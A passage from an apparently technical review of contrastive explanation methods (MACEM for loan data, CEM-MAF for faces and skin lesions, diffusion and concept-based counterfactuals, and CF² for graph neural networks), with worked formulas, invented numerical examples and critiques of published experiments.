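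This argument is about what a reader finds interesting, but a contrastive explanation is supposed to describe what a model responds to, and the two can differ. If a median income is enough to secure a loan, it is strong evidence for approval, however ordinary it looks. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply to a worry of this kind by observing that most explanation methods implicitly make the same assumption. Methods that highlight pixels treat a blank image as containing no information, although a classifier may assign it to some class with high confidence. This observation is correct, and MACEM at least makes the assumption explicit, but the assumption still has to be justified for each feature.

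### Moving towards the base values and away from them

Once each feature has a base value, "keeping" and "adding" features can be defined by distance from that value. Each feature in a pertinent positive must be no farther from its base value than it was in the original application, while each feature in a pertinent negative must be no closer.

Write x₀ for the original application, x for the altered one and b for the list of base values. For the pertinent positive, the program minimises

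c · f_pos(x) + β‖x − b‖₁ + ‖x − b‖₂² − γ p(x)

and for the pertinent negative it minimises

c · f_neg(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂² − γ p(x).

The hinge losses f_pos and f_neg come from the original method and are computed from the model's scores for x. The last term rewards realistic applications, where p(x) estimates how probable an application like x is. This term replaces the autoencoder, but Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to zero in all their experiments. Nothing therefore discouraged combinations of features that no real applicant would have. When every base value is zero and no feature can be negative, the permitted changes are the same as for the digits.

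The sum for the pertinent negative keeps it near the applicant, whereas the sum for the pertinent positive brings it as near as possible to a person who is typical in every respect. If the model rejects that typical person, and the rejection clears the margin κ, then the typical person is the pertinent positive for everyone the model rejects, and the explanation lists no features. Artelt and Hammer noticed the same empty explanation for the all-black digit.

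### A rejected application

Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an applicant from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features each. A decision tree had rejected the application. According to the pertinent positive, the tree would still have rejected it if the applicant had not needed a co-applicant and had owed less on credit cards. According to the pertinent negative, the tree would have accepted it if the applicant had had more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

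The first half has become an "even if" statement, which is the form of a semifactual. For the digits, a pertinent positive was a set of pixels that were enough for a 3. Here the caption lists things that could have been different without helping. That is useful to know, but it is nearly the opposite of a list of reasons, and it conflicts with the paper's own scoring rule. The paper ranks the features of a pertinent positive by each feature's remaining distance from its base value, divided by the feature's standard deviation. A feature that has moved all the way to its base value therefore scores zero, even though an "even if" sentence might mention it first.

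The second half departs further from the everyday meaning of "presence". Two of the three "additions" are reductions, a lower instalment rate and fewer dependants, which count as additions because they move away from the base values. A small cut in the instalment rate is therefore an addition for an applicant at or below the median but a deletion for someone just above it. In the second case, the search for a pertinent negative isn't allowed to use it.

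This definition rules out some of the most ordinary advice. The Alan Turing Institute guide gives £5,000 more in annual income as an example of a change that would get a loan approved. For a rejected applicant whose income is £10,000 below the median, a £5,000 raise moves income towards that base value, so MACEM cannot propose it. It can only propose a lower income or one at least £10,000 above the median. Applicants with low incomes are the most likely to want to know whether a modest raise would have been enough.

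### One applicant, three sets of base values

The choice of base values can change both halves of an explanation while the model and the applicant stay the same. Take an invented model that uses only income and debt, in thousands of euros:

score = income − 2 × debt − 20.

The model approves a loan if the score is 0 or more. Our applicant earns 30 and owes 10, which gives a score of −10, so the model rejects the application. Amounts are whole thousands to keep the arithmetic simple. "Smallest" means the fewest features, and we break ties by choosing the shortest distance.

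| Base values | Model's output for them | Pertinent positive | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| income 0, debt 0 | rejected (−20) | income 0, debt 0 | income rises to 40 |
| income 42, debt 8 (medians) | approved (6) | income 35, debt 8 | debt falls to 5 |
| income 25, debt 0 (a new borrower) | approved (5) | income 25, debt 3 | income rises to 40 |

If the base values are zero, the pertinent positive is empty, because the model also rejects an application with no income and no debt. If they are medians, the model still rejects the application when the debt is set to its median, so the explanation is the low income alone. If they are a new borrower's values, a debt of only 3 is enough for a rejection when the income is set to its base value, so the explanation is the debt.

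The choice of base values also changes the advice. Raising the income to 40 would get the loan approved whatever the base values. But when the base is the median income of 42, an income of 40 is closer to it than 30 was, so it no longer qualifies as a pertinent negative. The pertinent negative is instead a debt of 5, which is farther from the median debt of 8 than 10 was. So with medians, the problem is the income and the advice is to pay off debt, whereas with the new borrower, the problem is the debt and the advice is to earn more.

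Reaching that debt of 5 poses a further problem. Debts of 7, 8 and 9 are not permitted, because they are all closer to the median than the original 10. When the program takes a small step from 10 to 9, the projection returns the debt to 10, the nearest permitted value. A search in small steps would stay at 10 and might report that no pertinent negative exists.

### Finding the way with queries alone

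The original method followed gradients, and MACEM has to estimate them. The program picks a random direction u, moves the application a short distance μ in that direction, and submits the result to the model. The change in the loss, divided by μ, gives the slope in that direction. It then multiplies the slope by the direction and averages over q directions, for an application with d features:

estimated gradient of f at x = (d/q) · Σ [(f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ] · u.

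(The formula printed in the paper divides by μ twice, presumably by mistake, because calculating a slope takes only one division.) The factor d compensates for a random direction pointing only partly along any one feature.

As an example, take two features and a true gradient of (3, −1). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which has the wrong sign for the second feature. Along (0.8, −0.6), the slope is 3 and the estimate is (4.8, −3.6). The average of the two estimates is exactly (3, −1) because these directions happen to be perpendicular. Random directions seldom are, so many of them are needed.

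Dhurandhar and colleagues used 100 steps, with 50 directions at each step. With one more query per step for the unmoved application, a run takes about 5,100 queries for each half of the explanation. They also cite a bound on the squared error, whose main part grows with (q + d)/q, where q is the number of directions and d is the number of features. This factor is 1.4 for German Credit, which has 20 features, and about 98 for their largest dataset, which has 4,869, so 50 directions give a very noisy estimate there.

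The bound also assumes that the model's output changes smoothly, which isn't true of a decision tree. A tree sorts applications into a small number of groups using tests such as whether the income exceeds 35, and everyone in a group gets the same probabilities. If a step leaves the applicant in the same group, the output doesn't change and the estimated slope of the loss is zero. The step μ therefore has to be long enough to cross one of the tree's thresholds. All the paper's experiments used trees and forests, so the theory didn't cover the models tested, and the evidence for the search is how well it worked in practice.

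### Turning categories into distances

A program cannot move a loan purpose a short distance away from "furniture". MACEM therefore converts categories into numbers between 0 and 1 according to how often they occur. If c_max is the count of the most frequent value, a value with count c gets the number

r = (c_max − c)/(c_max − 1).

The paper's example has three values, A, B and C, which occur 11, 6 and 1 times. A gets (11 − 11)/10 = 0, B gets (11 − 6)/10 = 0.5 and C gets (11 − 1)/10 = 1. The search treats these as ordinary numbers and rounds to the nearest category before each query, so anything below 0.25 becomes A, anything from 0.25 to 0.75 becomes B, and anything higher becomes C. If an application has the value B, a pertinent positive can change it only to A, and a pertinent negative only to C.

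The formula divides by c_max − 1 so that values with similar counts end up close together. Dhurandhar and colleagues explain in the 2018 version that two values that occur 50 and 49 times are about equally interesting and should be easy to swap. The formula places them at 0 and 0.02, while it places values that occur 50 and 10 times at 0 and 0.82. If β is 0.1, as it was for the digits, the first swap adds about 0.0025 to the penalty and the second about 0.75, or 300 times as much.

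Rarity is an odd measure of distance, though, because it ignores meaning. A used car could be farther from a new car than from a holiday. Swapping two common values also adds almost no distance, which may have unwelcome results. In a dataset with about as many men as women, changing the applicant's sex would count as one of the smallest changes available. And two values with the same count get the same number, so the rounding rule can't tell them apart.

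The alternative, simplex sampling, does not order the categories. It represents each categorical feature as a list of probabilities, such as 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. To score an input in this form, the program draws categories with these probabilities, queries the model for each draw and averages the results. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider this method better founded in theory, but every evaluation requires many extra queries, and they used the frequency mapping in their experiments.

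### Tests on five datasets

The datasets were German Credit, a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, a sky survey, measurements of patients' spines, and 476 molecules that people had rated for smell. For each, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a decision tree and a random forest of 100 trees on three quarters of the data, explained the predictions for the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The base values were medians and modes, except for the molecules, where they were zero. In the FICO data, the researchers replaced the special codes for entries without an ordinary value with 0. This would give the tutorial's applicant who had never missed a payment the same record as someone who had just missed one.

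The researchers compared MACEM with LIME, which does not return an altered application, so they built stand-ins from LIME's feature scores. For a pertinent positive, they took the original application and reset to its base value every feature that LIME scored as counting against the prediction. For a pertinent negative, they reset every feature that counted in favour, although MACEM's definition forbids moving features toward their base values in a pertinent negative. LIME's designers did not intend it to produce either kind of example.

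All of MACEM's positives kept the predicted class, and all of its negatives changed it. Among the substitutes built from LIME, 33% to 96% of the positives kept the class, depending on the dataset and model, and 9% to 49% of the negatives changed it. MACEM scores 100% because, like the original method, it returns only candidates that pass this test. The LIME procedure makes one attempt and doesn't check the result against the model. The 100% covers only the explanations MACEM returned, and the paper doesn't report how many searches ended without one.

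The comparison of feature rankings is more informative. The researchers reset features to their base or original values, measured how the class probability changed, and correlated the resulting ranking with each explanation's ranking. MACEM's correlation was higher than LIME's in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The margins were small for German Credit (0.68 against 0.64 for the tree's positives and 0.70 against 0.68 for its negatives) and larger elsewhere, up to 0.81 against 0.53 for the sky survey's tree. MACEM's own correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.82, so in some cases its ranking agreed only weakly with the model's behaviour. Because the test of the positives uses the same base values as the explanations, it cannot reveal a bad choice of base value.

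Another test measured whether the explanations picked out the right features. The right features came from the training example that met the definition of a positive or a negative and was closest to the base values, or from MACEM's own answer if that was closer still. MACEM again won 19 of 20 comparisons, but this is to be expected because its own answers sometimes set the standard.

Decision trees allow a better comparison, because anyone can read off the tests that led to a decision. In one German Credit case, the two highest-ranked features of the pertinent positive were the first two tested in the tree. The last two tests used the features ranked first and third in the pertinent negative. Dhurandhar and colleagues saw a similar pattern for over 80% of the inputs in German Credit and the smell data. This makes sense, since the smallest change that alters a tree's decision will usually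 involve one of the last tests, while many applicants in a class share the first ones. The pattern is the paper's best evidence that pertinent positives and pertinent negatives give a reader different information.

Finally, an expert in finance and an expert in neuroscience each judged 50 randomly chosen explanations as reasonable or not, without knowing which method had produced them. The last column of the table, calculated from the validity results, gives the expected number of LIME's negatives, out of 50, that would change the model's prediction.

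| Data and model | Reasonable positives, MACEM / LIME | Reasonable negatives, MACEM / LIME | LIME negatives expected to change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, tree | 41 / 34 | 39 / 15 | 5.1 |
| Credit, forest | 44 / 27 | 38 / 19 | 4.5 |
| Smell, tree | 43 / 34 | 40 / 18 | 6.6 |
| Smell, forest | 41 / 32 | 39 / 20 | 9.6 |

The experts clearly preferred MACEM's negatives. The evidence for positives is weaker. If the two sets were independent samples, a difference like 41 against 34 would occur by chance about one time in ten, although all four comparisons point the same way.

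The last column shows how far the experts' judgement differed from the model's behaviour. The finance expert thought 15 of LIME's negatives for the tree gave some indication that the class would change, but only about five would have changed it. The expert accepted 39 of MACEM's negatives, all of which changed the class, and rejected the rest.

### What the software asks for

Anyone who uses these methods through a library has to choose base values or accept someone else's. *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021) introduced an open-source library from the company Seldon that includes the original Contrastive Explanations Method. Its base values are set through no_info_val, which takes one number for all features or a separate number for each. There is no default, and the program stops with an error if the user has neither set a value nor asked for one to be computed from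 training data. The computed value is each feature's median or mean. Seldon's manual page for the method, *CEM*, describes this approach as naive and says that domain knowledge is very important. It recommends the method for images and for tables without categorical features, which excludes much of a loan application.

Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem* suggests, as a possible improvement, looking for values equally distant from the different classes, which would be closer to "no information for the model" than medians are. Using medians can also cause a problem in the code's search for a pertinent positive, where the model classifies the difference between the original input and the moved one. If the no-information value is zero, this difference is a fainter version of the input, as it should be. But if an applicant earns 50 and the median is 30, moving the income all the way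 to the median leaves a difference of 20, so the model classifies somebody who earns 20. Subtracting each feature's median before training the model avoids this by making the no-information value zero.

As of October 2026, the library's latest release was still version 0.9.6, from 18 April 2024 (Alibi, 2024), and Seldon had by then replaced its Apache licence with the more restrictive Business Source License. Seldon lists the method as suitable for models that a user can only query, provided they are differentiable, which excludes the trees and forests in the MACEM experiments.

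The credit tutorial in AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) uses the Contrastive Explanations Method to explain decisions to the bank's customer. The loan officer gets similar past applicants, and the data scientist gets rules that describe the whole model. AIX360's reference pages contain little guidance on base values. In mid-2026, the heading "Contrastive Explainers" in *Local White Box Explainers* had nothing under it. *Local Black Box Explainers* documents a different tool, which searches the training data or a set of examples provided by the user for the most similar cases of another class. It would show a rejected applicant a few real people who got the loan. This tool has no setting for a base value and doesn't need one, because it doesn't distinguish between adding and removing features.

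## Faces and skin lesions: adding concepts instead of pixels

Nobody can say what value is ordinary for one pixel of a colour photograph, the way a bank can for income. The pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Raising all three makes it paler, which adds ink to a white digit on a black background but turns black hair grey on a face. Drawing in a dark beard would mean lowering the numbers. Raising only one of them changes the colour of the skin. The pixels of a face also depend on each other, so brightening a few of them soon produces something that no longer looks like a face.

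*Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019; revised and retitled 2021) defines adding to an image in terms of concepts such as bangs, makeup or roundness. An addition must raise the score of at least one named concept without lowering the score of any other. The method, CEM-MAF (Contrastive Explanations Method using Monotonic Attribute Functions), gets each score from an attribute function, which takes an image and returns the score for one concept. A higher score always means more of that concept.

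### Where the concepts come from

The faces come from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Luss and colleagues chose eleven of these labels as concepts: high cheekbones, narrow eyes, an oval face, bags under the eyes, heavy makeup, lipstick, bangs, and grey, brown, black or blonde hair. For each concept, they trained a small network on 10,000 photographs to give a score near 1 if the concept is present and near 0 if it isn't.

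The skin lesion photographs come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and have no such labels. The researchers therefore trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and can draw new images from other codes. They used a variant that discourages correlations between the numbers, hoping that each would control one visible property. They then varied the numbers, looked at how the drawn lesion changed, and picked ten that, by their own reading of the images, seemed to control size, roundness, darkness and border sharpness.

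A generative model also keeps the altered images realistic. For lesions, this model is the VAE. For faces, Luss and colleagues used an existing generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish generated faces from photographs. The search for a pertinent negative changes the latent code rather than the pixels directly, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce.

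### The two objectives

Write z₀ for the latent code of the original image x₀, z for the code of a candidate, D(z) for the image that the generator draws from it, and gᵢ for the attribute functions. To find the pertinent negative, the program minimises

γ Σᵢ max{gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(D(z)), 0} + β‖g(D(z))‖₁ + c · f_neg + η‖x₀ − D(z)‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂².

- The first term is the rule against deletions. It charges γ for every unit by which a concept's score falls below its original value, and nothing for a rise.
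- The second adds up the sizes of all the concept scores in the new image, to discourage the program from adding more concepts than it needs.
- The third is the hinge loss of the original pixel-based method, computed for D(z).
- The last two keep the new image close to the old one, in its pixels and in its latent code.

As in the original method, the program makes nine runs of 1,000 steps with different values of c. It then returns the successful candidate whose latent code is closest to z₀.

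The search for a pertinent positive works on the original photograph. The program first divides it into 200 superpixels, small patches of neighbouring pixels, and gives each patch an entry in a mask M, where 1 keeps the patch and 0 blanks it out. With δ for the masked photograph, it minimises

γ Σᵢ max{gᵢ(δ) − gᵢ(x₀), 0} + β‖M‖₁ + c · f_pos.

The first term penalises any concept that the masking seems to introduce, the second penalises every patch that the program keeps, and the third is the same hinge loss for positives as before. During the search, the entries of M can take any value between 0 and 1. The program then restores the patches one at a time, starting with the highest entry, until the classifier returns the original class.

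The method does not use the generator to find pertinent positives. Eleven patches of a face on a blank background don't look like any photograph in CelebA, and the blank area still has a colour that the classifier may respond to. The new definition of addition therefore solves the problem of base values only for pertinent negatives.

### A face and a lesion

The face classifier has eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. It labels one photograph as a young man who is not smiling, and the pertinent negative as a young man who is smiling. According to the explanation, the difference is high cheekbones, and the classifier labels the original photograph as not smiling because they are absent.

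In the new image the man's mouth is also longer, as in a closed-mouth smile. The caption could not mention this change because the mouth is not among the eleven concepts. A smile also lifts the cheeks, so a network that has learned to detect high cheekbones probably responds to smiles as well. If so, the explanation is nearly circular, since it attributes the "not smiling" prediction to the absence of a smile. We can't tell from the caption whether the classifier responded to the cheeks, the mouth or both.

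The positives for unsmiling faces keep patches of skin or hair and leave out the mouth. This makes sense, since a face with its mouth blanked out isn't smiling either, but it tells the reader little. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make a similar observation about brain scans in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. A sufficient set of pixels can show where a tumour is but is much less informative for a scan that the classifier labels tumour-free, so they use counterfactual images for those scans instead.

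The lesion example works better. A classifier with seven classes labels one lesion a melanoma, and the pertinent negative is a rounder lesion that the classifier labels a nevus, an ordinary mole. The pertinent positive keeps black and brown parts of the original lesion. Both fit what doctors look for, because melanomas tend to be asymmetrical and seldom have one solid colour. When Luss and colleagues kept only the area that Grad-CAM highlighted, the brown part was missing and the classifier no longer returned melanoma.

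The other lesion examples from Luss and colleagues make it harder to say what counts as an addition. The pertinent negatives include lesions that are "darker", "lighter", "rounder" and "more oval". The method counts either an increase or a decrease in a latent number as an addition, depending on which one adds a concept. But a single roundness score cannot rise both when a lesion gets rounder and when it gets more oval. Perhaps different latent numbers produced these changes, or perhaps some of the changes were deletions. If the opposite of every property can also be added, the rule against deletions no longer excludes much.

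### The bangs that disappeared

In one published example, the program broke its own rule against deleting concepts. The classifier labels a photograph as a young woman who is not smiling, and the pertinent negative is a young man. According to the explanation, he has a single hair colour instead of her black hair with brown highlights, and he lacks her bangs. Luss and colleagues explain that they enforce the rule by regularisation, which penalises deletions but does not prevent them. The original method's projection step has no counterpart for concept scores, because the program controls only the latent code and each change to the code may alter several scores at once.

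Luss and colleagues list both γ and β as 100 for the faces, which makes the rule even weaker. An invented face might score 0.9 for bangs, 0.1 for high cheekbones and 0 for everything else.

| Change | Deletion term (γ) | Sparsity term (β) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| bangs fall to 0.4 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| cheekbones rise to 0.6 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Losing half the bangs adds 50 to the first term and subtracts 50 from the second, so the total doesn't change. Adding cheekbones raises the total by 50. If the program follows the printed formula, then, its concept terms together penalised additions but not deletions, the reverse of the intention. This happens because the second term penalises all the concepts in the new image, including those already in the photograph. Penalising only the increases or setting γ well above β would avoid the problem. For the lesions β was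 only 1, so the rule was much stronger there.

### How much of the picture is enough

Luss and colleagues measured the positives on at least 100 images from each dataset. Two of the datasets come from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes and shoes. For these, they selected individual pixels, out of 784 per image, instead of patches. The last column of the table shows whether the classifier's confidence rose as they added the selected features in order of importance, with −1 being a perfect score.

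| Images | Method | Features kept | Same class | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CEM-MAF | 11.1 | 100% | −0.57 |
| Faces | LIME | 66.0 | 56.8% | −0.41 |
| Faces | Grad-CAM | 32.0 | 32.6% | 0.11 |
| Skin lesions | CEM-MAF | 25.8 | 100% | −0.73 |
| Skin lesions | LIME | 79.3 | 98.9% | −0.61 |
| Skin lesions | Grad-CAM | 174 | 97.4% | −0.42 |
| Clothes | CEM-MAF | 52.1 | 100% | −0.50 |
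| Clothes | LIME | 236 | 95.1% | −0.47 |
| Clothes | Grad-CAM | 330 | 58.0% | 0.19 |
| Shoes | CEM-MAF | 38.9 | 100% | −0.41 |
| Shoes | LIME | 240 | 100% | −0.58 |
| Shoes | Grad-CAM | 210 | 78.8% | −0.27 |

The 100% is again true by construction. A fairer comparison of size would have restored patches in LIME's order until the class came back, then counted them. Even so, on faces, LIME often failed to preserve the class with a third of the patches, while CEM-MAF preserved it with about a twentieth. The correlations are better evidence, since no stopping rule guarantees them. CEM-MAF leads clearly on the colour images and barely on the clothes, and LIME leads on the shoes.

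None of these figures measures the pertinent negatives, the main novelty of the method. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020), which presents a rival method, includes a test of them. The researchers trained a classifier to separate smiling women from all other CelebA faces. They turned each method's answer for 30 faces into a direction in latent space, then measured how far they had to move in that direction to change the class. They had to move farthest with CEM-MAF, a distance of 2.7, compared with 2.0 for their own method and 2.1 for an adapted LIME. CEM-MAF also got the influence of the attribute "male" wrong. On artificial images for which the researchers knew the true rule, its directions had a similarity of 0.64 to the rule, compared with 0.93 for their method and 0.72 for LIME.

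The test involves few faces, and it is somewhat unfair to a method that is supposed only to add concepts. Moving a smiling man into the class of smiling women requires removing "male", and a pertinent negative can't remove concepts, so the method can't make the most direct change. Still, a reader who uses a pertinent negative to judge what the classifier is most sensitive to would be misled.

### Trousers, sneakers and a few stray pixels

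Because Fashion-MNIST images are grayscale, Luss and colleagues could run the 2018 method on them alongside CEM-MAF. They used four latent variables as concepts: sleeve length, shoe mass, heel length and waist size. CEM-MAF added sleeves to a pair of trousers and filled the gap between the legs with fabric, which changed the classifier's prediction to "coat". The 2018 method found no pertinent negative for the trousers with a reasonable number of added pixels. It did find one for a sneaker, which the classifier labelled a sandal after changes that a person can hardly see. CEM-MAF added a heel and more fabric to the sneaker, and the classifier labelled it an ankle boot.

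Luss and colleagues say that the 2018 method usually flips a few pixels in this way, and that it did better on handwritten digits because digits have much more structure. They show six items and give no count of failures. They also don't report whether they ran the method with its autoencoder, which should prevent such stray pixels.

The classifier does change its answer when those few pixels change, and CEM-MAF hides this weakness by drawing only plausible shoes. Kelly and colleagues would see that as a drawback, because they want to audit medical classifiers and expose tiny, medically meaningless changes that turn "healthy" into "diseased". They also object that a generator explains one black box with another, so nobody can tell whether a change comes from the classifier or the generator. CEM-MAF adds attribute networks to the generator, and Luss and colleagues leave the effect of errors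 in those networks to future work.

Neither method produced good positives for the clothes. The few pixels that are enough for the model to predict "T-shirt" mean nothing to a viewer. LIME and Grad-CAM highlight more of the shirt, and their explanations look better, but Luss and colleagues remark that these amount to saying that it is a T-shirt because it looks like one.

### Asking 200 people

Luss and colleagues ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each with 100 participants who worked in information technology. Each participant completed 24 trials with CelebA photographs. In each trial, participants saw a photograph, the classifier's answer and one explanation, and rated how useful the explanation was on a five-point scale. They then saw a second explanation of another kind and rated how much it added to the first. One survey compared CEM-MAF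 with LIME and Grad-CAM, and the other presented the pertinent positive and the pertinent negative as separate explanations.

CEM-MAF received the highest ratings on both questions, though Luss and colleagues call its advantage slight. In the second survey, participants rated the positives about as useful as Grad-CAM, so the advantage came mainly from the negatives. The difference between CEM-MAF and Grad-CAM was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0018 and 0.0006. But with about 800 first ratings per method in that survey, even a small difference can reach significance.

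A rating measures whether people feel they understand, and they may be wrong. Luss and colleagues considered three tasks that would have tested understanding, but rejected them all. In the first, participants would have used the explanations to classify the faces, but anyone can recognise a smile without help. In the second, they would have changed an input to get a different result, which is easy with a table but hard with a picture. In the third, they would have guessed the classifier's answer from the explanation, which would have favoured methods that show more of the face.

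The first reason holds for smiles but not for skin lesions, which most people do need help with. The third is weaker, because the researchers had already limited LIME to as many patches as the pertinent positive. They could also have shown participants an edited face, such as one with added makeup, and asked whether the classifier's answer would change. That would have tested directly whether people learn anything about the classifier from the negatives.

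The format of the explanations is a more serious problem. Participants read the pertinent negative as words, such as the addition of high cheekbones, while the other explanations were highlighted pictures that they had to interpret. Luss and colleagues think the negatives seemed most useful because they were more direct, and suggest adding text to the visual explanations in future work. If they are right, a caption such as "the skin around the lips" might have helped LIME as much. In the first survey, CEM-MAF also had the advantage of combining two explanations.

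The limit on LIME's patches may have mattered too, because participants found pictures with few patches less useful. This preference is a problem for pertinent positives in general. A pertinent positive of just two patches can be a warning that the classifier needs suspiciously little evidence, and Luss and colleagues recommend using it that way, but people who want to feel that they understand will still give it a low rating.

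### Diffusion models and learned concepts

Newer programs that alter faces mostly use diffusion models, which draw an image by removing noise step by step. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a photograph, then removes it while the classifier's gradients steer the result towards the other class. At each step, a mask confines the changes to the pixels with the largest gradients, 5% of the image for a smile and 10% for age. One of the paper's measures counts the attributes that changed, which would detect an unreported change like the longer mouth.

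*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model itself. A user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant part of the picture. Because the classifier is part of the generator, it isn't obvious how to apply this method to an existing classifier. Both programs return only an image of a different class, and both are as free to remove things as to add them.

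Kelly and colleagues do not use a generator. For an image labelled healthy, their program finds the most similar image labelled diseased and a minimal set of its pixels that is sufficient for the diseased label. It then shifts the pixels in a small area of the healthy image towards those values until the classifier's label changes. It succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans within a distance at which a GAN and a diffusion model did worse, and on 67% of 277 skin lesions. The program uses both a sufficient set and a changed image, but they come from different patients. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

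CEM-MAF selects the foil automatically, but other methods let the user choose it. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, explain why an image classifier predicts one class rather than any other class the user picks. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) describes how to divide the difference between two classes' scores among automatically extracted concepts. This produces a score for each concept, as in feature attribution, rather than a pair of examples.

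The closest successor is the method in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), which returns both halves of an explanation for the same image. They take their concepts from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, so a concept needs only a few sentences of description and no labelled photographs. Their program erases chosen concepts from the classifier's internal representation of the image, then lets the classifier finish its computation. One half is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the class when the program erases all the others. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" was enough, which suggests that the classifier relies on the setting. The other half is a minimal set whose erasure changes the class.

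That second half removes things where a pertinent negative adds them, but erasing a concept can also add to the image. A concept's strength is negative when, roughly, the image resembles the concept less than an average image does, and erasing the concept then raises its strength to zero. For one group of ships, the second half was "bay", with a positive strength, and "countryside", with a negative one. Erasing both makes the image less like a bay and somewhat more like countryside.

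By definition, the concepts in the first half should keep the class whichever of the other concepts remain. Checking every combination would take too long for vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original prediction, and they report experiments that support this. Under that assumption, a single check with all the other concepts erased is enough. The flu classifier violates the assumption. Fever and cold pass the single check for the patient who also has sputum, but restoring the sputum changes the prediction to pneumonia.

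## Graphs and learned representations: one objective for both sides

The 2018 method searches separately for the features present and the features absent, and the two results may not form a coherent explanation. Some later methods use one search for both, and the clearest example explains the predictions of graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining its numbers with those of its neighbours. It can then classify single nodes, or average the lists to classify the whole graph.

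### One mask, two conditions

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, call their method CF², for counterfactual and factual reasoning. Their program learns a mask M that selects some of the graph's edges. (Another mask can select node features in the same way.) The selection has to meet two conditions. The selected edges alone must get the same class as the whole graph, and the graph without them must get a different class. The program minimises

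‖M‖₁ + λ(α · L_f + (1 − α) · L_c)

where

L_f = max{γ + P(rival | selected edges) − P(original | selected edges), 0}

L_c = max{γ + P(original | remaining edges) − P(rival | remaining edges), 0}.

"Original" is the class of the whole graph and "rival" is the most probable other class. The margin γ, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5, works like κ in the 2018 method. ‖M‖₁ keeps the selection small, and λ sets how much the conditions count relative to size. The weight α divides the emphasis between the conditions, and its value of 0.6 in the main experiments slightly favours sufficiency.

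During the search, the mask may select a fraction of an edge. Afterwards, the program keeps every edge whose mask entry is above 0.5 and drops the rest. Because of this rounding, the final explanation may fail one of the two conditions even if the original mask met both.

### A molecule with two nitro groups

Tan and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a molecule that a network classifies as mutagenic (causing genetic mutations). The reason is nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitrogen and two oxygens attached. CF² selected the nitrobenzene. A method that searches only for sufficient edges also selected some bonds from neighbouring rings. One that searches only for edges whose removal changes the class selected just three bonds, enough to break the structure but not to identify it.

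Dinitrobiphenyl, a slightly harder molecule, shows what α does. It consists of two nitrobenzenes joined by a bond. Without the hydrogen atoms, each nitrobenzene has nine bonds and the whole molecule has 19. Suppose a classifier gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 if a graph contains at least one complete nitrobenzene, and 0.1 otherwise. A condition that holds then adds nothing to the sum, because the right class leads by 0.8, and a condition that fails adds a loss of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.3. The table gives the whole sum for λ = 1,000, the value Tan and colleagues used for their mutagenic molecules.

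| Selected bonds | Number | Sufficient alone? | Removal changes the class? | Sum, α = 1 | Sum, α = 0.6 | Sum, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | no | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| one from each nitrobenzene | 2 | no | yes | 1,302 | 782 | 2 |
| one nitrobenzene | 9 | yes | no | 9 | 529 | 1,309 |
| one nitrobenzene and one bond of the other | 10 | yes | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| the whole molecule | 19 | yes | yes | 19 | 19 | 19 |

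With α at 1, only sufficiency counts, and the program selects one nitrobenzene, although the molecule would still be mutagenic without it. With α at 0, only removal counts, and the program selects two scattered bonds that would not make a molecule mutagenic by themselves. For almost any value in between, it selects the same ten bonds. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' results on two datasets, where the exact value of α mattered little and every intermediate value did better than either extreme.

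The example also suggests that sufficient explanations need not contain superfluous edges, since the size term removes them even when α is 1. In the experiments, the method that searched only for sufficient edges had to return a fixed number, 15 for molecules, whether or not that many were needed.

The single mask makes the two statements consistent, because both are now about the same bonds. The ten bonds are still awkward to read. Nothing marks the one that belongs to a second nitrobenzene, and although removing all ten changes the class, removing any one of them does not, so "necessary" applies only to the set as a whole.

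### Sufficiency and necessity scores

Tan and colleagues score a method by the percentage of its explanations that meet each condition. They compared CF² with GNNExplainer, which searches for edges that preserve the prediction, and CF-GNNExplainer, which searches for deletions that change it. A third method, Gem, also had lower combined scores than CF². Each cell gives sufficiency first and necessity second.

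| Data | GNNExplainer | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity of molecules | 97.4% / 71.8% | 7.5% / 96.3% | 100% / 97.4% |
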